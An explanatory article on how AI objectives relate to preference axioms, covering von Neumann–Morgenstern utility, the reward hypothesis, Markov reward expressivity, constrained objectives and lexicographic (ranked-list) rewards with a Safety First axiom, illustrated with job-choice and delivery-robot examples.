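# Extending AI preference orderings to richer structures: which formal rules survive

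## Preference orders and the rules they are asked to obey

A preference ordering ranks options by how desirable someone finds them. Decision theorists start from such rankings and work out when numbers can represent them, whereas designers of AI systems mostly start with the numbers. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designer assigns a number, called the reward, to each step, and the system searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible on average. This approach assumes that any two courses of action are comparable, that nothing matters infinitely more than anything else, and that a gamble is worth the average of its results. For objectives that don't fit these assumptions, researchers have proposed ranked lists of numbers, infinite values, orders with gaps in them and even circular preferences. Each proposal gives up at least one rule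 that ordinary numbers obey, so this section begins with those rules.

### Ties and gaps

Suppose Maya has three job offers, from a theatre, a school and a bank. The notation $A \succsim B$ means that she considers A at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) defines two other relations in terms of this one. Maya strictly prefers A to B, written $A \succ B$, when $A \succsim B$ holds and $B \succsim A$ does not. She is indifferent between them, written $A \sim B$, when both hold. When neither holds, A and B are incomparable.

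A preorder is a relation, read as "at least as good as", that ranks everything at least as good as itself and is transitive, so if the theatre is at least as good as the school, and the school is at least as good as the bank, then the theatre is at least as good as the bank. A complete order (also called a "total preorder") is a preorder with no incomparable pairs, though it may have ties.

Maya has no strict preference between the theatre and the school if they tie, or if there is a gap because they are incomparable. A small pay rise can distinguish the two cases. If the offers tie and the theatre then raises its salary slightly, the improved theatre offer must be better than the school's. If they are incomparable, Maya may still prefer neither after the rise, because her difficulty was not that the offers were evenly matched. The logician Sören Halldén built this distinction into his 1957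 logic of "better". In one of his two theories, "equally good" means only that neither option is better, which includes both ties and gaps. In the other, two options are equally good when everything better than one is better than the other, and everything worse than one is worse than the other. The pay rise tests for equality in this stronger sense.

When a finite set of options has a complete order, numbers can represent it. Maya could give the theatre 3, the school 2 and the bank 1, or she could give them 100, 7 and 0, because only the order of the numbers carries information.

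### Gambles

Few real choices have certain results. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and $pA + (1-p)B$ denotes the lottery that yields A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. The plus sign only separates the prizes. A prize can itself be a lottery, and the laws of probability then reduce the compound lottery to a simple one. For example, a coin flip between the school job and a second coin flip between the theatre and bank jobs gives a half chance of the school job and a quarter chance of each of the others.

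A ranking of sure outcomes is not enough to rank lotteries. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the simplest case, in which $x \succ y \succ z$ alone does not determine whether $y$ is better or worse than an even chance of $x$ or $z$. Averaging the numbers from the previous section does not help, because they record only the order of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even gamble on outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even gamble on outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now ranks above the first. Numbers suitable for averaging must therefore be based on preferences over the lotteries themselves.

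### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences over lotteries yield such numbers. Their conditions, in the form now usual, apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

1. *Completeness.* Any two lotteries are comparable: $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both.
2. *Transitivity.* If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
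3. *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged. For every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$.
4. *Continuity.* If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one: there is a $p$ from 0 to 1 with $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$.

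All four rules have critics. Whether completeness is plausible depends on what a preference is. If preferring A just means choosing A, completeness holds automatically, because Maya will end up doing something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may have no such judgement. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes being equally happy with an apple or a banana from being unable to weigh justice against mercy at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences also notes that many everyday choices need no complete ranking. For example, someone who knows which of five objects she likes best can leave the other four unranked. A common fallback, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is to require only that the gaps *could* be filled without breaking the other rules.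 Sets of utility functions are one way to make this precise.

Transitivity looks safer, but Larry Temkin has argued that different comparisons can depend on different features. Speed might matter between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C, and then nothing obvious prevents the three preferences from forming a cycle. John Broome replies that a fully described car does not become more or less desirable because of the car it is compared with; if the context changes something that matters, that change belongs in the description of the option. The other familiar defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each of which the agent's preferences allow, that leaves the agent with something worse than it started with.

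To justify independence, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh ask the reader to imagine that someone has already tossed the coin that decides between the common prize C and the contested one, but has not yet shown the result. If C came up, Maya's choice makes no difference. If it did not, she gets A or B, so she should choose the one she prefers. C should therefore not affect her choice.

Many people violate the axiom all the same, and on reflection they often do not want to take it back. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, an organiser draws one of a hundred tickets, and the prizes in dollars are these:

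| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people take gamble 2 over gamble 1 because gamble 2 is a sure thing, and gamble 3 over gamble 4 because they will probably win nothing anyway and may as well try for the larger prize. Within each pair the last column is the same, so under independence it should not affect the choice. Without that column, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. No assignment of utilities $u$ fits both preferences, because the first requires $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$ and the second requires the reverse.

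One can save the axiom by redescribing the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed 2,400 dollars counts as worse than simply winning nothing. This is reasonable if regret is part of what people care about. But redescribing outcomes can excuse any violation of any axiom, and a theory that no behaviour could violate gives no guidance. Lara Buchak instead weakens the axiom, letting an agent give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble.

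The standard objection to continuity is a bet of one's life against ten dollars. Many people think the bet is unacceptable however small the probability of dying. Yet the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, which is a bet of that kind. This example is a good reply to anyone who claims to rank survival above everything else. Someone who really did so would have to stay indoors, and would still face some risk there. But the example is evidence about how people act, and does not prove that a strict priority is irrational.

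### Finding the number

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for a finite set of outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, is that a preference relation over lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$, giving each outcome a real number, such that

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_i a_i\,u(x_i) \ge \sum_i b_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $x_i$ under A and B. Better lotteries have higher expected utility. The function is unique up to a change of zero and unit: $u' = k u + c$, with $k$ positive, represents the same preferences.

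The number comes from a break-even question. Suppose Maya ranks the theatre first, the school second and the bank last, and let $u(\text{theatre}) = 1$ and $u(\text{bank}) = 0$. She can have the school for certain, or a lottery that gives the theatre with probability $p$ and the bank otherwise. If she is indifferent between them when $p = 3/4$, then $u(\text{school}) = 3/4$. If the endpoints were 5 and 1 instead, the school would be at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up.

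A fourth offer shows why comparing averages gives the right ranking. Suppose a tutoring agency has a break-even point of 0.3, and compare two coin flips, one between school and tutoring, the other between theatre and bank. To Maya, the school is exactly as good as a 0.75 chance of the theatre, and tutoring is as good as a 0.3 chance of it, with the bank as the alternative in both cases. By independence, she can replace each job with its equivalent lottery. The first coin flip then becomes a chance of $0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.525$ of the theatre, against 0.5 in the second, so she should take the first. Continuity guarantees that the break-even points exist, and completeness and transitivity guarantee that the comparisons are consistent. The full proof is essentially a general version of this calculation.

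Utilities measured this way are not comparable between people. Maya's brother might give the same answers as Maya to every break-even question and still find all the jobs dreadful. The theorem also holds in both directions. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that if no utility function represents someone's preferences, those preferences must violate at least one of the four axioms.

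### Choices that follow one another

An AI agent usually makes a series of choices, and the standard model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation.

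Discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a small $\gamma$ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards, and that practitioners commonly choose a value close to 1 so that it looks ahead. When $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, discounting also keeps the sum of an infinite sequence of rewards finite.

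Under the best policy, the value of a state equals its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, a relation called the Bellman recursion.

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

Maya holds a junior post worth 5 a year. She can stay, or spend a year in training worth 0 and then hold a senior post worth 8 a year permanently. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the senior post is worth $8/(1-0.9) = 80$, so training is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 80 = 72$, while staying forever is worth 50. She should train. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the senior post is worth 16, so training is worth only 8, while staying is worth 10, and she should stay. The two options are equal at $\gamma = 5/8$.

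A planner can find this out without listing her possible careers, because it works out the values of later states once and reuses them. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) notes that the policy that takes the action with the highest bracketed total in each state is optimal. This works because multiplying two numbers by the same positive $\gamma$, or adding the same reward to both, never reverses their order, so a better continuation always makes a better whole.

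A history is the full record of what happened and what the agent did. A policy acting in an environment produces a probability distribution over histories, which is a lottery, so preferences over lotteries of histories also rank policies. The four axioms then imply a utility for each whole history, but they allow preferences to depend on the past. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe an agent that satisfies all four axioms but whose preferred next state depends on how it reached its current one, so it has to remember its route. Reducing the utility of a history to a reward for each step requires a further axiom.

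### What an objective needs

Anyone who replaces the single number with a richer structure should check what happens to seven properties.

- Transitivity lets separate comparisons add up to a ranking, so that a system which has learned A over B and B over C needs no extra lesson about A and C.
- Independence lets a planner judge one branch of an uncertain future without looking at the branches that its choice cannot affect.
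- Continuity puts a finite price on every trade-off, and it prevents a minute change in a probability from overturning a clear preference.
- Comparability of all pairs means that the objective settles every choice, with no need for a tie-breaking rule from outside.
- The existence of a best policy gives an optimiser something to find. Even a complete order can lack one: if Maya may name any salary strictly below 50,000, every salary she names has a better one above it. Where some options are incomparable, the usual substitute is a maximal option, an available option to which no other available option is strictly preferred. A finite set always contains one unless strict preferences run in a circle.
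- Step-by-step planning keeps the computation manageable, since two actions a step already make more than a billion possible action sequences in thirty steps.
- Resistance to money pumps protects the agent, and whoever relies on it, from a loss that its own preferences walk it into.

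## What a single reward number requires of preferences

The four axioms give every complete history a utility, but a reinforcement learning agent receives its reward one step at a time. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Bowling and colleagues set out to establish exactly which preferences make this reward hypothesis true.

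They first had to define the hypothesis precisely. They take a goal to be a preference relation over lotteries of finite histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, it always produces a lottery over histories that is at least as good. They sum rewards with a discount that may differ from step to step. A discount of 1 throughout gives a plain total, a constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a 0 marks the end of an episode, such as a finished game. The hypothesis holds for a goal if some reward and discount rank all policies as the goal does.

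On this reading, the four axioms guarantee a kind of reward. The reward for taking step $t$ after history $h$ is the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h \cdot t$ is $h$ followed by $t$. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But computing them can require a complete memory of the past, which few agents have. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires a fifth axiom.

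### The fifth axiom

Preferences over lotteries can also show how much better one thing is than another. Suppose A beats B by $\alpha$ times as much as C beats D:

$$u(A) - u(B) = \alpha\,[u(C) - u(D)]$$

Moving the negative terms across, dividing by $1+\alpha$ and writing $p$ for $1/(1+\alpha)$ gives

$$p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(D) = p\,u(B) + (1-p)\,u(C).$$

The weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery. A claim about the size of two gaps therefore becomes a claim that someone is indifferent between two lotteries, which can be stated without utilities.

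Discounting is a claim of this sort. Write $t \cdot A$ for the step $t$ followed by A. If $t$ has discount $\gamma(t)$, then $t \cdot A$ should beat $t \cdot B$ by $\gamma(t)$ times as much as A beats B. Substituting into the formula above, with $p$ now equal to $1/(1+\gamma(t))$, gives the axiom that Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference:

$$p\,(t\cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t\cdot B) + (1-p)\,A$$

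In Maya's career, a training year is again worth 0, a junior year 5 and a senior year 8, with a discount factor of 0.9. The senior year is worth 3 more than the junior year. If a training year comes first, the senior year is worth 7.2 and the junior year 4.5, so the difference falls to 2.7, which is 0.9 times 3. Suppose Maya can choose between two lotteries. The first gives a 10/19 chance of training followed by a senior year, and otherwise a junior year at once. The second gives a 10/19 chance of training followed by a junior year, and otherwise a senior year at once. Both have an expected utility of about 6.16, so she is indifferent, as the axiom requires. If she did not discount, the lotteries would be fair coin flips, and she would not mind which job the training delayed.

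The reward now follows in a few lines. Choose the utility function that gives the empty history 0, and define $r(t)$ as the utility of the step $t$ on its own. Let A in the axiom be any history $h$, and let B be the empty history. Taking utilities on both sides and multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ leaves

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is the discounted sum that reinforcement learning uses, and applying it repeatedly breaks any history into rewards for single steps. Conversely, if utilities have this form, then $u(t \cdot h) - \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ equals $r(t)$ for every $h$, and rearranging that equality for two different histories recovers the axiom. Preferences therefore satisfy the five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and step-dependent discount represent them, which is Bowling and colleagues' theorem. The designer can still choose the unit of reward but can no longer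 choose its zero point, because adding a positive constant to every step's reward would favour longer histories.

Pitis (2019) had already added three conditions to the original four axioms and derived a discount that varies with the state and action, arguing that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference one might consider rational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh then needed only one extra axiom, memorylessness, which says that A is at least as good as B exactly when $t \cdot A$ is at least as good as $t \cdot B$. Putting $t$ in front of every lottery therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only the zero and unit of utility can change. The change of zero is the reward $r(t)$, and the change of unit is a positive multiplier on everything that follows.

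Memorylessness allows the multiplier to be larger than 1, as when a course doubles the value of every later year of Maya's life. A discount between 0 and 1 does not allow this. If the discount could be any positive number, the two axioms would be equivalent. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also give a stronger axiom, additivity, which requires the multiplier to be exactly 1.

If the multiplier varies from step to step, one history can have a better opening and a better continuation than another but a lower total, even when the multiplier never exceeds 1. This cannot happen under additivity. Suppose one opening is worth 2 and multiplies everything afterwards by 0.1, while another is worth 1 and multiplies everything afterwards by 1. If the first is followed by a continuation worth 10 and the second by a continuation worth 5, the first history totals 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 and the second totals 1 + 5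 = 6.

### A budget that breaks two axioms

Designers often want an agent to maximise one number while keeping another within a limit, a problem known as a constrained MDP. For example, the designer of a delivery robot might want it to deliver as many parcels as possible on average, provided that its average energy balance is at least 0. Any plan that meets this limit ranks above any plan that does not.

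| Plan | Expected parcels | Expected energy balance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| Even mix of A and C | 0.5 | 1 |
| Even mix of B and C | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A ranks above B because B exceeds the energy budget. When each is mixed evenly with C, both plans are within budget and the one containing B delivers more parcels, so the ranking reverses. This violates independence. The designer also cannot get the same ranking by giving each unit of energy a fixed value in parcels, because ranking A above B requires a value of more than 4 parcels, while ranking A above C requires a value of less than half a parcel.

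Continuity fails too. Let A now be (5, 0), B (1, 0) and C (0, −1), so that A is best and C worst. Any mixture of A and C with some chance of C overspends on average and ranks below B. Without any chance of C, the mixture is just A, which ranks above B. No mixture is exactly as good as B. (Giving up continuity but keeping independence leads to ranked lists of numbers.)

Bowling and colleagues make both points with an example in which an agent chooses twice between two actions, L and R. In their continuity case, they treat the history RR as over the limit, although their payoffs put it within the limit. Replacing RR with LR fixes this small error. Csaba Szepesvári had already shown in 2020 that constrained problems do not in general reduce to a single reward.

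The designer's energy limit can make the robot abandon its own plan. Suppose a coin toss will produce either C or a choice between A and B. Before the toss, the best plan is to pick B if the choice comes up, because the energy that C would save keeps average use within the limit. Once the choice has come up, B exceeds the limit, so the robot picks A, even though it has learned nothing that it had not planned for. Bowling and colleagues think that this is harder to defend than a breach of independence in general. The designer could answer that the limit applies to an average, such as a yearly electricity bill, and have the robot stick to its original plan. That is coherent, but the robot's choice then depends on what would have happened had the coin landed the other way, which ordinary step-by-step planning ignores.

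### Tasks that no Markov reward picks out

One can also start from behaviour and ask whether a reward could produce it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who has a task in mind and gives a learner a reward to maximise. The designer might describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, or as a partial ranking of either policies or histories. For each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

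A single deterministic policy is easy to encourage. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, Alice can give +1 whenever Bob does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever he does not. Choosing rewards is harder when she also cares how the other policies rank.

Abel and colleagues' first counterexample has two states, and an agent that takes action 2 in the first state never reaches the second. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second. But a policy that takes action 2 in both states produces the same history, and so earns the same reward, because the two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Alice might well care about that difference, as an employer might care whether a clerk who never handles cash would steal it.

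This example breaks Bowling and colleagues' starting assumption that preferences over policies follow from preferences over the histories they produce. It does not break any of the five axioms. The example would also fail if there were a small chance of landing in the second state, because a reward could then give the two policies different values.

The other counterexample is more serious. Alice accepts exactly the two policies that take different actions in the two states. For example, a robot moves back and forth between a kitchen and a study and should play music in exactly one of them, and either will do. With a Markov reward, the reward it gets in each room depends only on what it does there. So the total for "music in the kitchen only" plus the total for "music in the study only" equals the total for "music in both" plus the total for "music in neither". The two acceptable policies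 therefore cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones, and if both acceptable policies are optimal, all four are.

Temporal indifference fails here because silence in the study is better after music in the kitchen, and music is better after silence. Under the axiom, an earlier step can shrink or close the gap between two continuations, but it can never reverse which one is better. Adding memory to the robot's state solves the problem. If the state includes what the robot did in the last room, Alice can give it +1 for doing the opposite in this one. Bowling and colleagues credit a follow-up paper by Abel and others with a general construction of this kind.

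Such tasks also arise outside specially built cases. For example, no Markov reward on a grid expresses "always move in the same direction" when any of the four directions is allowed. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

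That failure comes partly from a strict standard, which requires all acceptable policies to tie for best. Alice could instead let some acceptable policies score higher than others, as long as each beats every unacceptable one. If she accepts every policy in the shuttling example except "music in both", a reward that slightly favours silence in each room meets this looser standard. No reward meets the strict one, because any reward that makes the three acceptable policies tie also makes the fourth tie with them. The original task remains impossible even under the looser standard, because the two sums still have to match. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) uses the same counterexample to argue for using several reward numbers at once, while *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares Markov reward with many other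 formalisms.

### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a bolder claim than the original hypothesis, because it is about where intelligence comes from, not just how to represent goals. It proposes that perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities associated with intelligence all develop because they help an agent to collect reward. One example is a squirrel, whose many skills all serve something like keeping hunger away. Another is an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help or even found a company. The paper allows for competing objectives, but holds that one number can represent weighted combinations of them, and that a solution to the general problem will cover the special cases.

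*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent built for lists of rewards can also handle a single reward, which is just a list with one entry, but an agent built for single rewards cannot handle lists. It also points out that weighted sums cannot reach every sensible compromise. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Whatever the weights, one of the lopsided plans has the highest weighted sum, so the balanced plan is never selected.

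This is a good objection to weighted sums, but not to single numbers. A designer could score each complete history by the smaller of its two totals, which gives the balanced plan 4 and the others 0. This utility function satisfies the four original axioms and fails only temporal indifference, because the value of the next point depends on the totals so far. An agent that keeps track of those totals can still use a Markov reward. Vamplew and colleagues' other example, a strict priority of one objective over another, does rule out a single utility number, because it violates continuity.

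Similarly, a single reward number can represent some attitudes to risk but not others. Silver and colleagues are right that it can represent a risk-averse utility, such as one that rises more slowly as the total grows. Bowling and colleagues consider a penalty on variance instead. Their agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. If the penalty is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received. They suggest that extra memory solves the problem, but memory is not a complete answer because a variance penalty can violate independence. If the score is the mean minus the variance, a certain 10 beats a certain 0. When each is mixed evenly with another 0, the scores become −20 and 0, which reverses the order.

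Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals seek food, water, company and relief from pain. Some brain regions may value all of these on a common scale, but their relative values change with circumstances, so a hungry animal values food more. This evidence is weaker than the mathematics. If hunger is part of the state, a single reward can depend on it, and we would then expect the relative values to change.

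TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticised the claim as almost meaninglessly vague and short of specific evidence. The +1 and −1 trick lends this criticism some support, since nearly any fixed behaviour maximises some reward, so finding such a reward explains very little.

Three years later, Abel took a more moderate view. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) keep the reward hypothesis as a useful way to organise research, but want designers to recognise that writing down a Markov reward commits them to all five axioms. Completeness worries them in particular. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they note that a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball but not simply "greater", and that happiness and justice may be no easier to compare. A set of utility functions can represent options that can't be compared, but a single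 reward can't.

### Writing the number down

If a designer's preferences satisfy every axiom, a suitable reward exists, but someone still has to find it. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an engineer who can describe the squirrel's behaviour as maximising "survival" still doesn't know from that how to build a signal that would produce a squirrel.

Bowling and colleagues give a method for recovering the reward and discount from preferences. It sorts every single step, along with each step taken twice in a row, and finds the lottery between the best and worst items that is as good as each one. When a step's reward is not zero, comparing the step with its repetition reveals the discount, because $u(t \cdot t) = (1+\gamma(t))\,r(t)$. The method is efficient for a computer that can query the preferences at will, but impractical for a person in all but the smallest problems. An agent with four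 actions that observes twenty yes-or-no facts has about 4.2 million possible steps, so the designer would have to judge about 8.4 million items consistently.

Starting from acceptable policies avoids those questions but requires knowledge of the environment. Abel and colleagues calculate how often each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from it in one action, visits each state. Given these frequencies, the requirement that one policy earn more than another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A standard solver either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. The frequencies depend on the environment, and Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments while no single reward works in both. Alice therefore has to know which environment Bob will work in.

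In practice, designers have to guess how bad a scuffed wall is compared with a dropped fork, and a poor guess can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Vamplew and colleagues see the pebble collector less as a triumph than as something like the well-known thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. They recommend keeping the objectives separate, so that a self-driving car, for example, would track travel time, energy use and expected harm as distinct quantities. People could then see which trade-off the car had made and change it without retraining the car from scratch. The car could also hand over to a human when it was unsure which trade-off they would want.

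These advantages are plausible, but Vamplew and colleagues offer no experiment comparing the two designs. Separate objectives also don't settle the hardest question, which is what rule the car should use to trade minutes against injuries. If that rule satisfies the five axioms, a single reward could produce the same driving, but it would be harder for the people responsible for the car to inspect and correct.

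## Strict priorities: rewards as ranked lists of numbers

Suppose a delivery robot should minimise the risk of injuring anyone, and should compare plans by the number of parcels delivered only when their injury risks are equal. No number of parcels makes up for any extra risk, so these preferences violate continuity, and no single utility number can represent them. They do satisfy the other three axioms. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that, in general, such preferences still amount to maximising expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers (a vector), and the agent compares lists lexicographically: by the first entry, then by the second only if the first entries tie, and so on.

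The robot's list has two entries: the negative of the probability of an injury, and the expected number of parcels. A plan with a 2% risk and 30 parcels has the list (−0.02, 30), which ranks below a plan with the list (−0.01, 3). Averages work entry by entry, so an even mixture of the two plans has the list (−0.015, 16.5).

Independence holds because mixing two plans with the same third plan shrinks every difference between their lists by the same factor. So the lists still first differ at the same entry, and the same plan is still ahead there.

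No scoring rule can replace the lists with single numbers and preserve their ranking. Suppose one did, for all lists whose two entries lie between 0 and 1. For each value $x$ of the first entry, $(x, 0)$ would score lower than $(x, 1)$, and some fraction would lie between the two scores. The intervals between these pairs of scores cannot overlap, so each value of $x$ would need a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions.

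A designer can change the zero and unit of each entry without changing the ranking. She can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For example, adding 1,000 times the injury entry to the parcel entry preserves the ranking, because if the injury entries differ, they settle the comparison, and if they tie, both plans gain the same amount. She cannot add parcels to the injury entry, since enough parcels could then outweigh an injury. In matrix notation, the permitted changes are $u' = Au + b$, where $A$ is lower triangular (it has only zeros above the diagonal) and its diagonal entries are positive.

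### How long the list can be

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) state Hausner's theorem with a list of finite length in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Hausner's own result also allows infinitely long lists, but they are finite if the space of lotteries has finitely many dimensions (Nakamura 2000, *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*). With $n$ outcomes, $n-1$ probabilities determine a lottery, so $n-1$ entries are enough.

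A finite list is always enough when there are finitely many outcomes, and it can be enough when there are infinitely many. Nakamura gives the example of someone choosing between gambles whose payoffs can be any amount of money in some range, who ranks them by average payoff and breaks ties by choosing the lower variance. The list needs only two entries, the average payoff and minus the average of the squared payoff. (When two gambles have the same average payoff, the one with the lower variance also has the lower average square.) Ranking gambles by average payoff minus variance can violate independence, but using variance only to break ties does not.

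Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gave a more direct derivation of these lists, and Nakamura later found a condition, stated purely in terms of preferences, that limits their length. The condition for two entries applies to any four lotteries $x_1 \succ x_2 \succ x_3 \succ x_4$ where every mixture of $x_1$ and $x_3$ beats $x_2$, however small the chance of $x_1$. The drop from $x_1$ to $x_2$ is then infinitely more important than the drop from $x_2$ to $x_3$. The condition requires that $x_3$ beat some mixture of $x_2$ and $x_4$, so the drop from $x_2$ to $x_3$ cannot also be infinitely more important than the drop from $x_3$ to $x_4$. The version for $n$ entries allows at most $n-1$ of these infinite ratios in a row.

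### Adding up lists over time

Shakerinava and colleagues then apply Hausner's theorem to an agent that observes a sequence of events. They assume memorylessness again, but allow for terminal events, such as the permanent shutdown of the robot, after which all continuations are equally good. Writing $\tau$ for the events that follow an event $e$, they derive

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau).$$

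Here $r(e)$ is a list of rewards and $\Gamma(e)$ is a matrix that replaces the discount factor. The derivation is the same as for single rewards, except that it uses one of Hausner's permitted changes, which has a lower triangular matrix, instead of a change of zero and unit. If $e$ is terminal, $\Gamma(e)$ is zero.

With two entries, the equation becomes

$$u_1(e\cdot\tau) = r_1 + \gamma_1 u_1(\tau), \qquad u_2(e\cdot\tau) = r_2 + c\,u_1(\tau) + \gamma_2 u_2(\tau).$$

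Through the number $c$, later results on the higher priority can change the lower entry, but the lower entry cannot change the higher one. Earlier work usually assumed that $c$ is zero. If the preferences also satisfy temporal indifference with one fixed discount, $\Gamma(e)$ simply multiplies every entry by that discount.

The general theorem's conclusion that the list is finite needs an extra assumption. Suppose the only event is a day of operation, and every extra day is infinitely more important than the one before. To compare two lotteries, each with finitely many possible results, the agent finds the longest run whose probability differs between them and picks the lottery that makes that run more likely. This order satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and adding a day at the start never changes it, but no finite list represents it. Nakamura's condition would rule out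 this order. Temporal indifference with a fixed discount would also rule it out, as long as there are finitely many kinds of event, because every utility would then be a weighted sum of finitely many reward lists.

### Safety First

A theorem that allows lists of any length gives a designer little idea of what to write down. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore add an axiom, Safety First, that leads to exactly two entries. It singles out one outcome, $o^\dagger$, as a disaster. For any lotteries $p$ and $q$ that carry no risk of disaster, and any probability $\varepsilon$ above 0,

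$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \prec q.$$

Any lottery with a chance of disaster, however small, is therefore worse than every safe lottery. Continuity still holds among the safe lotteries, so an ordinary utility $u'$ represents them. A safe outcome $o$ has the list $(0, u'(o))$, and the disaster has the list $(-1, 0)$.

The axiom compares a risky lottery only with a safe one, but independence extends it to pairs of risky lotteries. Suppose one lottery has a 0.100 chance of disaster and another has a 0.101 chance. Both contain the 0.100 chance, so independence lets us remove it from each. This leaves a safe lottery and one with some risk, and the agent prefers the safe one. The agent therefore minimises the probability of disaster first, and considers ordinary utility only when those probabilities are equal.

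Over time, the list for an event that does not end the history is

$$u(e\cdot\tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big).$$

Since $u_1$ is minus the probability of disaster, $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability of avoiding one later. If the robot delivers 5 parcels and then faces a 10% chance of disaster, those parcels count for 4.5. If disaster is certain, they count for nothing and the whole history has the list $(-1, 0)$. All disasters are therefore equally bad, whatever the robot achieved beforehand. In the general formula, this corresponds to the matrix

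$$\Gamma(e) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ r(e) & \gamma(e) \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1 in the top left corner means that a disaster next year is as bad as a disaster today. If that entry were 0.9, postponing an unavoidable disaster would make it less bad, and since disaster has strict priority, the robot would sacrifice any number of parcels to postpone it by a single step.

### Does a best policy exist?

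Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite lexicographic decision process has a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, that is optimal from every starting state and never needs to randomise. With a constrained objective, by contrast, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. Their proof handles one priority at a time. In each state, it keeps only the actions that are best for the first entry, then treats the second entry as an ordinary decision problem with those actions. Repeating this for every entry gives the policy.

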